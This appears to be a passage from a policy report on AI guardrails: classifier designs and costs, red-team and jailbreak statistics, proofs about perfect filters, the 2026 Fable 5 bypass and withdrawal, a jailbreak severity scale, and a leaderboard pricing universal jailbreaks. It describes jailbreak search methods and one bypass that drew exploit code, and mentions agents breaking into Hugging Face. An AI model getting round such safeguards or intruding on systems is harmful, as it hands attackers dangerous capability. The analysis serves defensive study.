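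Training the probe raised a difficulty. The training examples carry one label for a whole conversation, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same homework question, and one of them later turns into a request for a nerve agent. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, although nothing harmful has happened yet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two corrections:

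- The probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger it.
- Training gives most weight to the passages where the probe is most confident of harm. The shared opening then counts for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

In operation, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combination did better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. Two classifiers built from language models shared more of their mistakes, much as Yang found with language models that judged agents' actions. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

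The table compares the four designs. Computing cost is relative to the old pair of classifiers, not to an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
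| Probe, then classifier (final version) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, for rewards of up to $35,000. None found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, which was the test's standard for a universal jailbreak. One person found a high-risk jailbreak after 30 hours, and it worked on a majority of the questions. That meets the general definition in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on a majority of the questions in a domain.

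The final version has the lowest discovery rate in the table, but this is weak evidence that it is more robust than the design before it. Red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version and five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier design. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time by chance. The questions, rewards and guarded models also changed between rounds. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs improve on the original pair, since red-teamers found 8 high-risk jailbreaks in nearly a million attempts on the three newer designs combined.

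A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak does not show that none exists. Bounty hunters found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The researchers also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let harmful requests through, however good the classifier is.

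Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the final version flagged in a month of real traffic. When Anthropic measured the old design on real traffic, the rate was 0.073%, so the improvement is closer to a third. Both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

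The saving in compute is much more impressive. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version. A guardrail that adds so little can run on every conversation, and a competitor would have trouble arguing that it could not afford one.

### Fable 5 and the breadth of the ban

The false-positive rate depends on how much the policy forbids as well as on how good the classifier is. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With the launch of Fable 5, it began sending most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

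Anthropic said it made the ban this much wider because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at laboratory science. In one test, a model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised protein models at this task without specific training for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

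At launch, Fable's classifiers for all subjects combined sent requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries on Sonnet 4.5, because a session may contain many queries and Fable's classifiers also cover cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model.

The ban most affected biologists and doctors, whose ordinary work often resembles what it forbade. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic knew the ban would frustrate these users, but the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

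On 7 August the company announced a narrower ban. Over several weeks it had rewritten the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted outside experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the update sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 can now explain a patient's test results, teach biology and help doctors with many clinical questions. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers cannot use it for much of their work. As a safety margin, the classifier also blocks requests that are very probably harmless but close to the boundary.

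The update shows that a developer can correct a badly drawn boundary within weeks, far faster than any legislature could. It is harder to tell how much the correction weakened security. Anthropic says that the new classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research requests, which could mean a wide range of miss rates.

Managed access is meant to serve the researchers whom the filter still blocks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals a more permissive set of guardrails, and OpenAI likewise reserves its most sensitive biological functions for trusted users. Without such access, a strict filter might itself do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can withhold a legitimate idea that somebody needs to find a remedy, though they do not claim that any particular filter has done so. Still, if Fable 5 is as useful for developing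 treatments as Anthropic believes, blocking nearly all of that work must delay some treatments.

### How long an expert needs

Anthropic designed, ran and graded the tests of its own classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, provides a more independent check. Its staff work with the leading companies to attack their models, then report the weaknesses they find so that the companies can fix them.

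The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without guardrails would. The institute also compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the older one in about ten minutes, using a publicly known method. The newer one took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The comparison records only whether the models complied, so it does not show whether a novice could have used the answers.

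Progress has been very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, reports that attacks on the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A report that a model resisted thousands of hours of attack and a screenshot of it writing something vile may both be accurate but concern different subjects.

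Davies attributes the improvement to money and effort. When he entered the field, people thought that smarter models might recognise and decline harmful requests on their own, but he has seen little of this. In a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, differences in the models' scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Developers must therefore spend money on better guardrails for each new model. The institute adds that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend. This helps to explain why biological weapons filters are ahead, and it suggests that equal spending alone will not bring other filters to the same level.

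Newer evidence is mixed. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described an attack in which an unnamed AI system eventually supplied a recipe for a lethal mixture. The institute's team had also recently broken the guardrails on GPT-5.5 in about six hours. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The six-hour figure is the most recent the institute has published for a universal jailbreak, but it is weak evidence about biology. If anything, it may suggest that OpenAI had started to defend cybersecurity almost as well as biology, since Davies's team had broken an earlier model's safeguards against most harms outside biology in minutes.

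Hours of expert labour may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". If a computer can search for jailbreaks, the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and on how many attempts the provider allows before closing the account. Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

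Other testers report success rates instead of hours. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model tested in November 2026, it was 6.2%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.938¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one successful attempt is much less than a universal jailbreak. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. Results also vary widely between developers, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) confirms.

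How much protection seven hours provides depends on the attacker. A government laboratory or a well-funded group would spend months or years on a biological weapon and could easily spare an expert for a day. It might also need help with only one difficult step, in which case it would not need a universal jailbreak. The barrier is much higher for a lone novice. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts, and each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice.

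Anthropic has adopted this more modest aim. At the launch of Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible", so it tries to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. The UK AI Security Institute describes a similar benefit for society as a whole, an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can cheaply use it. Governments could use this time to prepare. The buffer eventually runs out, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, and sooner or later somebody will offer one with weak guardrails. Davies also expects attackers to keep improving, and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" when it comes to determined adversaries.

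### Whether a text filter could be perfect

People have eventually beaten almost every filter described so far. Amer and colleagues prove that for some policies, giving engineers more time would not fix this, though it might for others.

In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden texts. A filter is a program that receives a prompt and an answer, always finishes, and either blocks the answer or passes it. An exact filter blocks every forbidden answer the model could give and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some program can determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem is that, for a model that can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

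A decidable policy always has an exact filter, because the program that decides which texts are forbidden can serve as the filter.

Conversely, suppose someone has an exact filter and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They can run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), one after another, until it produces that text. The search always ends because the model can produce every text. They then give the filter the prompt and the text, and its output must be correct. This procedure works for any text, so it decides the policy. Therefore, if no procedure can decide the policy, no exact filter can exist.

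Any filter for an undecidable policy misjudges infinitely many texts. If it misjudged only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections, and the corrected filter would decide the policy. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, since a program can read the text once and look for each phrase. A ban on programs that would erase a disk is undecidable. For any program, we can build a second one that runs the first without doing anything else, and erases the disk if the first finishes. The ban covers the second program exactly when the first one finishes, so anyone who could apply the ban perfectly could tell whether any program would finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do this.

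A ban on help with chemical weapons does not fit neatly into either group, because it concerns what a reader might do with a text. Amer and colleagues prove that a ban on texts that lead a reader to a harmful act is undecidable, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any instructions perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. No chemist can do that, so the theorem does not prove that a perfect weapons filter is impossible. Anyone who cites it against Constitutional Classifiers overstates what it proves.

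Real models also stop at some maximum length, which removes another of the theorem's assumptions. Such a model can produce only a finite number of texts, so an exact filter exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each text. But the table would be too large to build, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of just 1,000 tokens. And if the policy is undecidable, no single method can produce a correct filter for every length limit.

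*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about filters with limited computing power. As Amer and colleagues summarize it, an efficient filter need not exist even where an exact one does. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems, such as those that protect encrypted messages, are too hard to solve in practice. A length limit may therefore make a perfect filter possible in principle but too slow to use. The result does not mean that every policy has this problem.

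None of these proofs sets a minimum average error, and Amer and colleagues show why with a simple construction. People ask a model for some things far more often than others, so a finite list of texts can cover, say, 99.95% of everything it will ever write. A filter could pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through and would wrongly block less than 0.05% of the model's output. Such a filter exists for every policy, including the undecidable ones, although no general method can compile the list for those. The theorem is therefore compatible with a refusal rate of 0.05% or far lower.

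Average error says little about an attacker, however, because an attacker deliberately looks for the rare texts that the filter misjudges. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss from each use of the model:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that this attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such an answer would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100 million comes from a capable attacker, 1% of those requests succeed, and each success causes $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per request, which is probably more than the provider earns from it. The formula does not include the filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic. To reduce the loss, a developer has to lower σ, which it can estimate only by having skilled people attack the system.

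If a law said a model must never help anyone make a chemical weapon, a provider could be sure of complying only by blocking a great deal of legitimate chemistry, and an inspector could never confirm compliance. Amer and colleagues therefore prefer rules that state a tolerated error rate. They add that such rules should name the people who will review the mistakes.

Even when the harm could be a pandemic, a rule for a weapons filter should tolerate some failure, because a rule that demands perfection can't achieve it and leaves the provider to choose the real error rate in private. A usable rule might cap refusals at 0.1% of ordinary queries and require that a team of outside specialists, with automated tools and several hundred hours, fail to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's tests already come close to this form. The rule would need a separate limit for professional biologists, who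 send so few of the queries that a filter could refuse nearly all of their work and still meet the cap.

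## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

If a rule tolerates some failures, someone has to judge how serious each one is. In June 2026 there was no agreed way to do this for cybersecurity. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department responded to a report of one bypass with an order that led the company to withdraw the model worldwide. The model was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

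### A voluntary procedure and two versions of one model

On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. It directed federal agencies to develop a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

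All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly gives officials no power to require a licence. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump called off its signing in May because he worried it would hold back American companies in their race with China, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved wanted a compulsory review, but David Sacks secured the shorter, voluntary one. The agencies had 60 days to design the procedure, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic launched its new models a week after the order.

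On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It also gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails, to some members of Project Glasswing, its managed-access programme for defensive cybersecurity. Glasswing has about 200 members, according to SC Media, and they include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Members had already been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in software.

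Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only guardrails prevent Fable 5 customers from using those abilities, so a complete bypass would give an ordinary customer something close to Mythos 5.

### Why cybersecurity is harder to guard than weapons knowledge

Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but programmers routinely ask models to look for mistakes in code. They have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and finding it is also an attacker's first step. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

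Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories, and trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell them apart.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
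| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing repairs, analysing malicious software | Allow |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Some of the prohibited activities have legitimate uses, since defenders regularly practise removing data or evading detection. Anthropic forbids them because they help attackers much more than defenders.

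The search for flaws falls into two categories, and the line between them is hard to enforce. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that widely available models can also find, because people can then repair them, but not the very complex flaws that only top experts would spot. A classifier that reads a request to check some code has no direct evidence of which kind of flaw the code contains. A classifier that reads the answer has more evidence, but the correct classification would still depend on what rival models can do, which changes every few months.

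Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, as it does for biology. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 for likely harm, and gives an ordinary code review 0.3 and a request to build a complete attack 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the attack request, but a wide safety margin might lower the threshold to 0.2, which would block both.

The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. If a prompting technique lowers every score by 0.2, the code review drops to 0.1 and gets through, but the attack drops only to 0.7 and is still blocked. The jailbreaker gains only what a less cautious developer would have allowed anyway. Real jailbreaks do not lower every score equally, and the margin does not help against one that works on the most harmful requests.

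Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. In the month before release, it also doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as do those about biology. The wide margin produced so many false positives that the guardrails became a "source of humor" among security experts on launch day, according to an open letter from security experts.

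### The bypass and the order

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's guardrails and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached senior officials. The officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

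At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

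Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, called the order a misunderstanding. The letter had given no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic added that recalling every model with such a weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure.

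The Commerce Department had relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technical information to other countries. It had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the use of cloud software was not one. A bill then before Congress would have given it the power it was using. The department also cited a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet its letter covered every foreign national. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress questioned what this new use of export law would mean for the rest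 of the industry in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The order was also badly matched to the danger. Under it, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not have used the model they might have helped to repair. It covered Mythos 5 too, although that version had fewer guardrails to bypass and went only to vetted organisations. Withdrawing Mythos 5 mainly took a tool away from people who defend computer systems.

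### The return

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. By the company's count, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

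This repair seems to add little security. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, and it wrote on 12 June that other public models could find such flaws without any bypass. If so, the user may get much the same result from the older model, and the main effect is to inconvenience other programmers. The classifier is more useful if the technique could have made Fable 5 produce something worse than Amazon's examples.

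Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on future releases and tell the government about malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic says it will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their guardrails, along with computing power and support from its engineers for the tests. These promises may matter more than the classifier because they apply to models that did not yet exist.

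### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It asked eight of them to demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw, and all eight succeeded, including its small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Kimi's weights are public, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not stop anyone from getting these results.

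The comparison covers only what Amazon reported, and the bypass may have allowed more. Weaker models might match a handful of examples and still fall well short of what Fable 5 would have produced for someone who kept using the bypass. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, partly addresses this concern in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said that users could not give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. He also said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

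The government never published its evidence, and public accounts of the bypass differ on the kind of flaws it let the model find. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. This matters because people can usually repair a known flaw before an attacker uses it, but they have no warning of an unknown one.

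Officials still had reasons to take the report seriously. They described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Anthropic considered the unguarded version too risky for general sale. One of Amazon's results, the code that exploited a flaw, also resembles something Anthropic lists as high-risk and intends to block, although Anthropic calls the bypass a borderline case that exposed only routine defensive work.

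Fable 5's guardrails had also failed before. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic still said on 12 June, and again at the end of the month, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, but then Anthropic's assurance is weaker than it sounds.

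On 14 June, Stamos and other security specialists published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it, including at least 26 from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that the bypass only made it possible to review code for flaws, which should not count as an attack. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at hacking but "not uniquely good". They added that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so American defenders need the best tools quickly.

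Two critics found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security company, said the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders would have no access to Mythos anyway. The letter's claims are in tension, because losing Fable 5 for a few weeks would hurt defenders a lot only if it could do much that other models can't. The signatories' case about the bypass is stronger than their case about the model, because their claim that the results in Amazon's report were ordinary does not depend on how good Mythos is.

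The judgment of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might have counted for more, because CAISI is the government's own testing body and is part of the department that issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new guardrails and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the old guardrails were that strong, the case for an emergency withdrawal looks weak. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's conclusion, without test results, and it concerns the guardrails as a whole, which could be strong and still have one serious flaw.

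The bypass looks minor on the public evidence. The government may have known something that would change this assessment, but it lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation. Officials who believed the model's guardrails had collapsed would probably have kept the controls longer or asked more of Anthropic.

### A scale for jailbreaks

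Anthropic concluded that the industry needs a common measure of jailbreak severity. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other Glasswing members. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

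An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass, using what Anthropic and others have made public.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools and weaker models cannot | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several flaws, but probably low |
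| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill with language models and few attempts | Hard to judge from public accounts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low while only the researchers, Anthropic and officials knew it |

Under the draft rules, a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment, which makes Amazon's bypass CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors cannot lower the final level, but they may raise it if they think the criteria understate the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak exposes a serious and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

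The result changes if the press accounts were right and the technique found unknown flaws that other models would miss. Capability gain would then score above zero, the other three criteria would count, and the same bypass could reach a level that calls for action. The scale would not have settled the June 2026 dispute by itself, because the two sides disagreed about the fact that determines the capability gain score, but it would have shown them what to test.

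The first criterion compares a jailbreak with the tools already available, so its result changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

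This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal does little good when attackers can turn to another, but it is a poor measure of the total danger. As open-weight models improve, more bypasses will score zero even if the attacks they assist become worse. And if several developers release equally capable models with equally weak guardrails, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing to what the others already offer.

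CNAS proposed a different scale in the same week, which rates a jailbreak by how many subjects it covers, how dangerous the released material is and how widely the method has spread. Its fourth criterion, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working while an agent carries out a long task, which is useful because real intrusions take many steps. CNAS would also have CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce the attack and try it on models from several companies. This testing would address the weakest feature of the June dispute, which was that the developer ran the only published comparison. But it would take time, and officials might still want a model offline while they waited.

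Anthropic published its draft scale after Fable 5 returned, asked for criticism and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks. It still calls the scale an early draft, and no government or industry body appears to have adopted it.

### GPT-5.6 and the release procedure since

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave them only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were. It expected a wider release within weeks. Sol, the most capable of the three, had improved in biology and cybersecurity. The government's concern was reportedly much the same as with Fable 5.

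A delay before release did less damage than a withdrawal, since no customer depended on the model yet. The delay also gave selected defenders a head start, as Glasswing does, except that the government now had a say in who received access. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and wrote that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The company had complied with a request it was formally free to refuse, two weeks after a single letter had led its main rival to withdraw a model. Zvi Mowshowitz was already writing of a "new ad hoc licensing regime" in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

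The procedure promised in the June order arrived on 4 August, when White House staff presented it to invited companies. Those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended or were briefed, as in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- It covers closed models, meaning those whose weights are not public, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither of those terms clearly.
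- Officials from several agencies review a model for 30 days before release. During that time the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.
- Open-weight models are exempt.

Reviewing a nearly finished model lets officials test its guardrails as well as its abilities, but leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems. The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds, because Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples.

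The secrecy also causes problems. Officials did not let those at the August meeting photograph or scan the document, so companies rely partly on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). Semafor reports that companies that were not invited may stay out of the scheme because they know too little about it. Keeping the tests of hacking ability classified makes sense because they could guide attackers or let developers train models specifically to pass them. Those reasons do not apply to the list of a company's obligations or the grounds on which officials might object to a release.

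Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The order forbids officials to read it as authority for licensing, but a company that declines a review has to consider that the Commerce Department might use export controls again. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria that a company could cite to challenge a refusal.

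The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm, a gap that became obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The framework was still unpublished two weeks later, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*.

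A 30-day review might well have missed Amazon's bypass. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers had attacked Fable 5's guardrails for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch, yet the bypass became known within three days of release. The framework's reported terms cover the period before a release, so they do little to settle who should judge the next bypass or how quickly a developer must respond.

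## Four developers' guardrails under the same attacks

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic ran the only published comparison with other models. Developers had usually compared a new model's guardrails with those of their own previous model, which can show improvement but not how the new model ranks against competitors. On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models from four American companies by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them.

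### How the test worked

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions that state no motive. Outside specialists reviewed these questions to check that they were realistic and had little legitimate use. The other half state a harmful aim openly.

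The researchers first asked every question ten times without any jailbreak. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the openly harmful requests.

The researchers then assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

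A language model scored the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to comply with the request, stay relevant to it and contain enough of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the model had counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

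The scoring was worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successful attacks. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of security than finding none in cyberattacks, where the scoring missed only 11% of successes.

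### What a universal jailbreak cost

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI calculated the first two costs by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so Grok's $58 is roughly $3,700 divided by 63. But many of the 63 may be small variations on one idea, and a real attacker needs only one jailbreak.

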